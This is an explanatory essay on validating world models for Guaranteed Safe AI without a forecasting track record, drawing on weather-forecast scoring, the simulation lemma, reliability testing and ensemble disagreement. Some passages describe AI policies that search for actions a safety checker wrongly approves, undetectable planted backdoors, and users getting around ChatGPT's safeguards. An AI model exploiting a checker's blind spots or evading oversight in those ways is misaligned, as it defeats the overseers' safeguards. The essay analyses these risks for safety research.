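# Substitutes for a forecasting track record in validating AI-safety world models

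## What scored forecasts provide and safety world models lack

In AI safety, a world model predicts what would happen in an environment if an AI system took a given action. Some proposals for safe AI use such a model to screen each action before the system takes it. A checker allows the action only if the model predicts acceptable consequences, so the safeguard depends on the predictions being right.

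Weather forecasters validate their models by repeatedly issuing predictions before the outcome and grading them afterwards. Each graded prediction is a scored forecast, and a long series of them from the same system or its predecessors is a track record. World models for AI safety have no track record in the open environments that matter most, such as an economy, a hospital or the internet. Researchers have proposed several substitutes: comparing several models of the same thing, averaging over models by how well they fit the data, attaching statistical error bars, declining to predict in unfamiliar situations, predicting only worst cases, paying adversaries to find mistakes, and running trials in a contained environment. Judging any of these requires knowing what a track record does for weather models and why a safety model can't simply build one.

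### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined this family of proposals. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world. The verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. Without a world model, a verifier can only check statements about inputs and outputs, such as "the program never issues this command". Most of what people want from safety concerns outcomes, such as "nobody gets hurt", and checking that requires a model of how commands lead to injuries.

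Critics object that proving safety "relative to the world model" merely moves the problem into the model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can carry its own uncertainty into the guarantee. In their simplest example, the specification covers *n* steps, and there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the AI is safe relative to the model, then the AI is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, while an ε of one in a thousand gives about 37%, which is too low to be useful. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from ε, which needs a source outside the proof.

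The paper ranks ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, for instance ones from the scientific literature.
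- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A single system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser model of the people around it. The looser model may list possible behaviours without giving their probabilities.

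This ladder ranks models by how people build and inspect them. It doesn't consider how accurate their predictions have been, although the paper names predictive accuracy as a main challenge for models that AI systems write. An AI weather model, for example, would sit at Level 1 because it is a trained black box, yet its scored forecasts provide better evidence of accuracy than anything available for an audited causal model of, say, how a city reacts to a new technology.

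### Scoring a weather forecast

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose rain falls on seven days out of ten, and four forecasters each give the same probability of rain every day:

| Forecast | Score on a wet day | Score on a dry day | Average over ten days |
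| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the real probability. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%. For a quantity such as temperature, the continuous ranked probability score compares the forecast probability that the quantity will be at or below each possible value with the outcome, which is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and adds up the squared differences.

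The 70% forecaster is also calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, and this forecaster has it without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. Proper scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell such days apart, so someone who said 95% before most of the wet days and 5% before most of the dry ones would score far better.

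Weather centres have kept such scores for decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a leading physics-based model, has archived its forecast scores since 1980, and the big centres exchange theirs every month under the World Meteorological Organization. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) found that ECMWF's four- and five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere were by then about as accurate as its three- and four-day forecasts had been ten years earlier. A gain of one day of lead time per decade became the usual rule of thumb. Progress has been faster with AI. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports a gain of about six hours over a predecessor little more than a year older. At the old rate, that gain would have taken two and a half years.

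### What the record supplies

Weather forecasts are scored against what the atmosphere does, so a modeller can't choose easy questions. The scores can still be somewhat too favourable, since centres mostly grade forecasts against their own reconstructions of the weather. Simmons and Hollingsworth therefore repeated the check against balloon measurements, which are more independent, and got quite similar errors for the northern hemisphere.

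Repeated forecasting lets people test claims about the model as well as the forecasts themselves. Between 1997 and 2000, ECMWF measured the benefit of each major upgrade in trials before adopting it. Simmons and Hollingsworth then calculated what the operational errors would have been if every upgrade had helped exactly as much as its trial suggested. The calculated errors closely matched the real ones, including a fall of almost a third in one-day errors for the northern hemisphere over four years, so the centre's pre-release tests had predicted performance after release. Many years of forecasts also cover many kinds of weather. Forecasts for the northern hemisphere were unusually poor in the year to August 1999, at both ECMWF and the UK's Met Office, and judging either model on that year alone, or on an unusually good one, would have been misleading.

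A track record also exposes overconfidence, whether or not anyone suspected it. Forecasters express uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model, and deriving probabilities from the spread of its members. If the members lie too close together, the forecast is overconfident. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found this problem in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for land temperatures in 2022. At short lead times, the spread was only about two thirds of what the actual errors warranted. Between 39% and 45% of record-breaking temperatures were above the forecasts of all 50 members. Fitting a standard statistical correction to the track record from 2018 and 2019 cut that share to between 9% and 16%. Only scoring could show that the correction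 overshot somewhat, making the ensemble predict more record temperatures than occurred.

### The dispute over AI forecasts of extremes

A recent argument among meteorologists shows how scoring forecasts helps with a hard question, in this case whether AI weather models can predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data. These models learn from a few decades of past weather, and by the early 2020s they matched or beat physics-based models on average.

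In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on the weather of 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any sample containing a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 and above). For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. All versions then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The full and control versions did fairly well. The version trained without strong storms barely predicted anything more intense than its training data contained, and when a forecast started from an already powerful cyclone, it predicted that the cyclone would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm,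 "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Yet it scored about as well as the other versions on ordinary global weather.

That last detail matters for safety. A model's validated domain is the range of conditions in which people have checked it against real outcomes. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was calibrated on and those in which it is used. Category 5 storms were a distribution shift for the reduced FourCastNet, and it had a blind spot there, meaning a region where a model is wrong with no sign of the error. Its average score did not reveal the blind spot because violent cyclones make up a tiny share of the world's weather. However, versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

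In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI weather models on local records worldwide. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, plus tens of thousands for cold and wind. The AI models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, across all weather, but HRES did better on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors on the records grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

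Several replies in October 2026 objected mainly on statistical grounds. Each AI model in the April paper issues a single forecast and is trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts the average of the possible futures. That average is seldom extreme, so it will fall short of record outcomes even if the model has learned that a record is possible. A fairer test would compare how much probability ensembles gave to the record.

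The AI models do well on that test. Wessel and colleagues found that two AI ensembles beat ECMWF's on record heat at every lead time, with Brier scores 21% and 24% better three days ahead. Only 9% to 21% of heat records exceeded the forecasts of all their members. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's at thresholds increasingly far past the old record. The AI advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose, but the results for wind were mixed and one small model did clearly worse than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's FGN model put more probability near the storm's true position than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. FGN still underestimated peak winds, and its ensemble had calibration errors.

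Some of these wins are weaker than they appear. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases at their most extreme heat threshold, each a single grid cell at a single time, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the AI advantage there came from giving low probability to records that never happened. On a measure restricted to the 28 that did happen, one of the winning models scored about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but someone planning for a heatwave may care more about how well a model forecasts the records that do occur.

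In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced much of the disagreement to this choice. (The second author, Zhongwei Zhang, was the first author of the April paper.) They scored one set of single-valued forecasts for 2022 in several ways. When they counted only the records that occurred, HRES generally won, as in April. When they also counted false alarms, AI models generally won at longer lead times. HRES had predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred; it missed 47% of the real ones, and 65% of the records it predicted were false alarms. Aurora, the best calibrated of the AI models, missed 73%, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. Scoring only the events that occurred favours the model that predicts extremes most often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The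 alternative score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Once Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from information, they found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes.

Scoring a forecast also requires data on what happened, and datasets can differ. In the data of Wessel and colleagues, ECMWF's analyses and ERA5, a widely used reconstruction, each show more than 600,000 heat records over land in 2022, but they agree on only about 317,000. Forecast rankings can reverse depending on which dataset is used for scoring. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations and found the AI ensembles ahead there as well, though by smaller margins at three days.

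The dispute isn't over. None of the October papers repeats the removal experiment, and as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, record-breaking weather in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. A model can therefore do well on local records and still have a blind spot like FourCastNet's. But the scores did narrow the question of whether AI can predict the unprecedented to how heavily to penalize a miss and which measurements to trust. This took only about six months, largely because each group could use archived forecasts and outcomes to regrade models on years outside their training data, without waiting for new weather.

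### Why a safety world model has no such record

A forecasting record can be misleading when the event is rare. If a deployment has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, a world model that assigns it that probability gets a Brier score of 0.000001 after each uneventful deployment. A model that assigns it zero probability gets a perfect score of 0, so the worse model has the better record until the catastrophe happens. A proper scoring rule favours the accurate model on average, but that average includes cases where the catastrophe happens, and some catastrophes would leave no later forecasts to score.

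Long runs without failure provide some evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even this conclusion is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The inference also holds only in the same driving conditions.

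Safety world models are also harder to score because their predictions are conditional on the AI's actions. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be checked whatever the forecaster predicts, but a safety world model makes a separate prediction for each action the AI might take, and only the prediction for the action taken can be checked. If the checker blocks every action with a predicted chance of harm above some limit, nobody learns whether the predictions for the blocked actions were false alarms. The record covers only actions with a predicted chance of harm within the limit. It also depends on the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. A new policy, or a more capable AI, may choose kinds of actions that the old one never tried, and an AI that searches hard for actions the checker will approve is liable to find ones for which the world model underestimates the chance of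 harm.

Deployment changes the world being modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and a record of a million clean miles would then describe driving conditions that no longer exist. People who want to defeat a safeguard adapt much faster. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. Since using powerful AI is likely to create novel situations, Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that distribution shift will occur.

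A safety world model could still have some scored forecasts. It could predict whether a piece of code will pass its tests or how a customer will answer an email, thousands of times a day, and people could grade every answer. That would be worth doing, and it would catch a bad model quickly. But a model could score well on common cases and still fail completely on the rare ones that matter, as happened in the cyclone experiment.

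Dalrymple and colleagues argue more optimistically that the AI systems people fear most are ones that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This seems right, but it only gives a reason to think that a good enough world model could exist. An overseer also needs to tell that model apart from one that merely looks good. For weather models, people can use forecast scores to do this.

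The lack of a track record matters more for uncertainty that comes from ignorance than for uncertainty that comes from chance. Uncertainty from chance (aleatoric uncertainty) remains even when the model is correct, just as a correct model of a die can't predict which face will come up. Uncertainty from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) arises when the model lacks data or has the wrong mechanism, and more evidence would reduce it. When ignorance is so deep that nobody can justify any particular probability, economists call it Knightian uncertainty, and Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle that too. A weather centre doesn't need to separate chance from ignorance, because a calibration check tests their combined effect. If events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, the source of the uncertainty hardly matters. Without outcomes to check against, someone has to estimate the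 ignorance separately. The difference between the model's probabilities and the real ones, called the model gap, is then unknown, and a model that omits a mechanism can't be used to calculate how much error the omission causes.

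## What makes evidence a guarantee

Every substitute for a track record supplies some evidence about a world model. To judge that evidence, we can ask what quantity it bounds, what premises the bound depends on, and whether anyone can check those premises without the real outcomes, which are missing.

Suppose an inspector draws 300 parts at random from a very large batch and finds no defects. The inspector can then conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the batch is defective. This is a guarantee, meaning a stated bound on error or harm that can be proved from stated premises. It depends on the draw being random, which the inspector can check because they control the draw.

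The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give for Guaranteed Safe AI has the same form. Here ε is the chance that the world model is wrong at each step. The mathematics is fine, but in an open environment nobody can measure ε without the missing outcomes, so the guarantee has a premise that can't be checked. Such guarantees can still be valuable. Cryptographers prove that a code is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, and they usually can't prove that it is hard. But people have attacked the best-known problems for decades, so the premise has something like a track record.

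Reassurance is evidence that makes a model more credible without bounding how wrong it can be. If a team of experts spends a month looking for mistakes in a world model and finds none, that is reassuring, but it sets no upper limit on the model's error. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which an AI model contains a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Testers could search for years without finding it. Still, reassurance sometimes deserves more weight than a guarantee, since a guarantee that the chance of harm is at most 90% is too weak to justify deployment.

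Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" more loosely. Their definition also admits a calculation whose estimate converges on a correct bound as computing time grows without limit. This guarantee holds only in the limit. After any finite time, the estimate may be too low because the calculation has not yet found some way for things to go wrong. The estimate is therefore only reassurance unless someone can also bound the remaining error.

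### From the model to the world

Let P be the real probability that an AI following some policy causes harm, and let Q be the probability that the world model gives to the same harm. Suppose the model gap is at most δ, so that no event's modelled probability differs from its real probability by more than δ. Then:

P ≤ Q + δ

A verifier can bound Q, but not the gap between Q and the real probability of harm. If it proves that Q is at most one in a million and the gap is 1%, the real probability could be as high as 1.0001%. Proving that Q is zero would lower this only to 1%.

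The gap adds to the modelled probability instead of multiplying it, so rare harms are the hardest to assess. A model with a gap of 1% can help someone tell a 10% chance of harm from a 50% chance, but not a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

However, the inequality requires more accuracy than safety needs. Only the probability of harm matters, and only errors that understate it are dangerous. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a television showing static. A model that omits the static predicts the environment badly but can still give the right value for every policy.

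Most plans take many steps. Suppose that at each step, from any state the AI might reach, the gap is at most ε. Now imagine running the world and the model side by side from the same starting point with the same policy, pairing their random events as closely as possible. While the two agree, the next step separates them with probability at most ε, so they still agree after *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If harm occurs in the world while they agree, it occurs in the model too, and Q already counts it. Any harm that Q misses has to come after they separate. Therefore:

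P ≤ Q + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ Q + *n*ε

When Q is zero, this is the bound that Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote. The form (1 − ε)ⁿ requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most ε *given* that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the safe form is 1 − *n*ε. The difference matters if the model's errors come in clusters, as they would if it lacked a mechanism. The two forms are almost equal when *n*ε is small, but with an ε of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the lower bound on the chance of safety is 37% under the first and zero under the second.

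The table shows how much harm the gap allows even when the AI is perfectly safe in the model:

| Gap per step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A model that is right 99.99% of the time at each step could still allow a failure in about one in ten runs of 1,000 steps. Reducing that risk to one in a million requires an error rate of about one in a billion per step.

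### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has had a version of this result since 2002, when Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and some agents practise inside a learned model of their environment. The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's expected total reward in the model and in reality. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it in two parts. The first bounds the difference in reward by the distance between the distributions of whole runs, and the second splits the same difference in reward into the model's errors at each step.

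An early mistake can spoil all later rewards, so the classic bound for total reward grows with the square of the planning horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. The bound for the probability of a single harm grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because the harm counts once.

The classic bound is also very loose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces this to the way the bound adds up errors, which eventually lets the model misplace more than 100% of the probability. If an agent earns at most 1 per step and discounts future rewards by 0.1% per step, its total reward can't exceed 1,000. With a gap of 1% per step, the classic bound allows an error of 9,990, about ten times that maximum. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the real and modelled distributions still overlap after each step, which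 gives a bound of 909.

They also proved that the size of the gap alone can't give a smaller bound, by constructing a pair of environments that reaches the existing one. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives the full reward, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a state that gives none. Safety has the same problem if the real world has a probability ε per step of an irreversible accident that the model omits, because the real probability of harm over *n* steps is then exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. So the growth with *n* can reflect real risk, and a better bound requires more information about the errors.

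The versions above require a small gap everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the gap over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, so errors elsewhere do no damage. An overseer can find the visited states and actions by running the model, but measuring the gap there requires real outcomes. In practice, researchers measure a model's error on data collected by an earlier policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the lemma for this case, which adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the old one.

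This additional term can be large when the new policy comes from a search that favours the model's mistakes. Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. The error at that transition could be close to 100%. A low average error in testing is therefore no evidence that ε is small for an AI that optimises against the model.

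Dann and colleagues propose training the model against an adversary, a policy that searches for the largest difference between its value in the model and its real value. In experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. This reduction is useful, but far smaller than the factor of 100,000 between an ε of one in 10,000 and one in a billion. The method also corrects the model with real data from the places the adversary finds, and nobody wants to collect such data for a catastrophe.

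### What direct testing would cost

The obvious alternative is to test the AI in the real world, without the model. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of N trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/N. So N trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3/N, which is how the inspector's 300 parts gave a bound of 1%. Showing that an AI fails in at most one run per million takes about three million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them fails.

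Three million runs of 1,000 steps each make three billion steps. Suppose the testers use a world model instead, and try to show by testing that its gap per step is at most one in a billion. Even in the easiest case, where the model makes definite predictions and each step is a pass-or-fail trial, they still need three billion clean steps. A world model therefore saves no testing by itself, but it does if there is another reason to believe that ε is small, or if many policies can share one model. Sharing works only while the new policies stay within the model's validated domain.

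American drivers, for example, have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse would take about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance, and their software would be long out of date by then.

Aviation has stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure per ten billion hours on average. The expected wait for a failure would be 1,141,550 years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Targets this strict can be reasonable, because even at one failure per billion hours,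 a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run perfectly for some time. They concluded that the system has a 50% chance of running perfectly for the same length of time again, so a thousand perfect hours justify even odds on another thousand. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe beforehand that the system will last a million, and the test then adds almost nothing to that belief.

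A development method's past success gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system on all ten previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives it a one in twelve chance of failing to do so on the next. Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Every repair may also introduce a new fault, which only another long run without failures could rule out.

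Engineers have tried to get around these limits by running three separately written programs and taking the majority output. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in ten billion hours. The premise of this guarantee is independence, and checking it takes about as much testing as checking the original claim. Butler and Finelli point out that if the programs really failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

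*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on its authors' 1993 paper, agrees that engineers can now run enormous numbers of tests on emulators, but says that the doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up is trustworthy. For an AI in an open environment, the test set-up is the world model. A billion simulated runs can bound Q very tightly but provide no information about the gap.

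None of this implies a universal limit on what testing can show. Readers had credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but the two replied that they had set none. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Testing may be feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that software receiving one input a month, and needing a tenth of a second to process it, would take about 16 days to test to the aviation standard. Standards bodies are aware of the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability but have not solved it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate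 ultra-high reliability.

### Does a proof only move the problem?

A proof can cover billions of cases at once, which is attractive because direct testing takes so many resources, but critics of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that it covers those cases only inside the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) uses the Mars rover Perseverance as an example. Engineers formally verified that the landing software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they didn't prove anything about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other four fifths. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal verification, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

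Dickson expects the modelling to be hardest for the threats that people worry about most, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. AI has become much better at proving theorems since then, but this mainly helps with Q. A valid proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the machine was built to match it.

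Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that with a proof relative to a world model "you've just moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, listing the things that could go wrong and arguing directly about why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

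The inequality supports the critics on the main point, because no proof about the model bounds δ. But moving a problem can be progress if it becomes easier to solve, and the defenders offer several reasons to think it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This helps, because people can challenge an assumption only if they can see it. But stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and an explicit ε without evidence is no better than an implicit one. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure some property, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. This seems too strong, since the inspector gets a bound without modeling how parts break, by assuming only that the sample represents the batch. The argument is more convincing for catastrophes, where the acceptable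 failure rate is too low to verify by sampling.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better reply. (Ammann also co-wrote the original proposal.) A guarantee doesn't require an exact model. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if no one knows what the temperature will be. In terms of the inequality, if the model allows for everything that might happen, its estimate of the danger is never too low, and the gap disappears from the bound however vague the model is. Much of Dickson's case is about precision, such as simulating every cell and measuring every initial condition, and Ammann's reply answers that part. But the guarantee still depends on the premise that the model has left nothing out. An engineer may be able to establish that for a machine's temperature, using physics and a safety margin. Littlewood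 and Strigini had already noted that engineers in other fields use design margins to cover the mismatch between a model and reality, but that software has no clear equivalent, because it fails on odd combinations of events rather than under some measurable stress.

Ammann also rejects the choice between proofs of zero risk and mere estimates, since someone can prove that a risk is at most 1%. That is correct, and Dickson was wrong to treat a failure rate of zero as the goal of the whole programme. But a proven 1% relative to the model needs the same δ as a proven zero. Another suggestion is to verify the AI for a short period at a time and shut it down if it can't be verified again. With an ε of one in 10,000, a period of ten steps has a bound of 0.1%, but a hundred such periods in a row bring the total back to 9.5%. Short periods therefore help only if overseers can notice in time that the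 model has gone wrong.

The two sides come closest to a direct test in their argument about DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed synthesis machines with a proof that they can't make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving DNA harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders answered that they had meant a narrower proof, that the machine can make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers might achieve that, because it concerns only the machine. The claim that everything on the list is harmless still needs support, and now rests on the board's judgement. This approach is good if the listed sequences have a long history of safe use. It would not work for a chatbot, where, as Dickson observes, a modeller can't even tell in advance whose minds to include.

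The same three questions apply to threat modelling, which does worse on the first because it doesn't bound anything. It also depends on a premise much like Ammann's, that the list of threats is complete. A proof relative to a world model at least shows how small the gap would have to be. Whether such a proof should be called a safety guarantee in an open environment depends on finding evidence that the gap is that small, and that evidence has to be easier to obtain than three billion clean steps.

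## Disagreement within an ensemble of models

The easiest way to get evidence about a world model's error is to train several models of the same environment and compare their predictions. This doesn't require waiting for an outcome or risking harm, and it works for any action an AI might propose, including actions that a checker would block. If the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but models that agree may all have made the same mistake.

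### Training an ensemble and planning with it

Suppose engineers have recorded a robot's movements as a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. To build a deep ensemble, they train several neural networks, often five, to predict the next state from the state and the action. The networks start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders, sometimes with a separate random resample of the data for each network. Training pushes the networks towards the same prediction where data are plentiful, but their random differences lead to different predictions where data are scarce.

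The ensemble's prediction for a state *s* and action *a* is the mean μ of its *M* members' predictions. The spread, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, is their average squared distance from that mean:

u(*s*, *a*) = (1/*M*) Σ ‖*f*ₘ(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *a*)‖²

If five members predict that a push will leave the robot moving at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 metres per second, the mean is 1.2 and the spread is 0.02. The square root of the spread is a standard deviation of about 0.14 metres per second, which people often use as an error bar.

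*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that uses such an ensemble. According to *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), the planner generates many candidate action sequences and simulates each one many times. It draws each next state from a network's predicted distribution, feeds that state back in to predict the following one, and adds up the predicted rewards. On a simulated running robot, two standard methods that learn without a model needed 8 and 125 times as much data as PETS.

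Two methods from 2020 used the disagreement to make an agent cautious. MOPO subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, so that the agent maximises *r*(*s*, *a*) − λu(*s*, *a*) and avoids actions on which the models disagree unless the expected reward is high. MOReL ends the simulated run with a very large penalty if the largest distance between any two members' predictions exceeds a threshold.

If a penalty like MOPO's always exceeded the effect of the model's error on the total reward, then by the simulation lemma the agent's real score would be at least as high as its penalised score in the model. This guarantee requires the ensemble's spread, multiplied by some constant, to be at least as large as the model's error.

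Even without that premise, such devices can be useful. In one experiment in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner that cut off simulated runs when the ensemble members disagreed improved on an existing policy, while the same planner without the cut-off did worse than that policy. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) used a similar alarm in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* while training a model of a walking robot, and reached comparable accuracy with about 72% fewer simulated steps. They set the threshold from the ensemble's typical disagreement late in a warm-up phase, so the alarm goes off when disagreement is unusually large, but this doesn't establish how large an error any level of disagreement implies.

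### Why agreement can hide error

Suppose each of the ensemble's *M* members has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. Each error then consists of a shared part with variance *r*σ² and an individual part with variance (1 − *r*)σ². The spread measures distances from the ensemble's mean, and subtracting the mean removes the shared part. The expected spread is therefore only (1 − *r*)σ² (dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M*). The error of the mean prediction has variance *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*M*.

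With *r* = 0.9, the spread reflects a tenth of the error variance. Averaging five members removes only 8% of the variance, and no number of members can remove more than 10%. An error bar based on the spread would have a half-width of about 0.32σ, while the typical error of the mean is 0.96σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, that bar contains the real outcome about 26% of the time instead of the expected 68%.

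The members' predictions don't determine *r*. Adding 10 to every prediction leaves the spread unchanged, so the same spread is compatible with a shared error of any size. But if one model gives a 1% chance of harm and another gives 9%, at least one of them is off by four percentage points or more, whatever the truth is. The spread therefore gives a lower bound on the worst member's error, but not the upper bound that safety requires.

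A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for some AI systems. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model to the same question correlated at 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging teams of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased and independent. When the members of a team debated for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% but their shared error did not change, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become far more confident without good reason.

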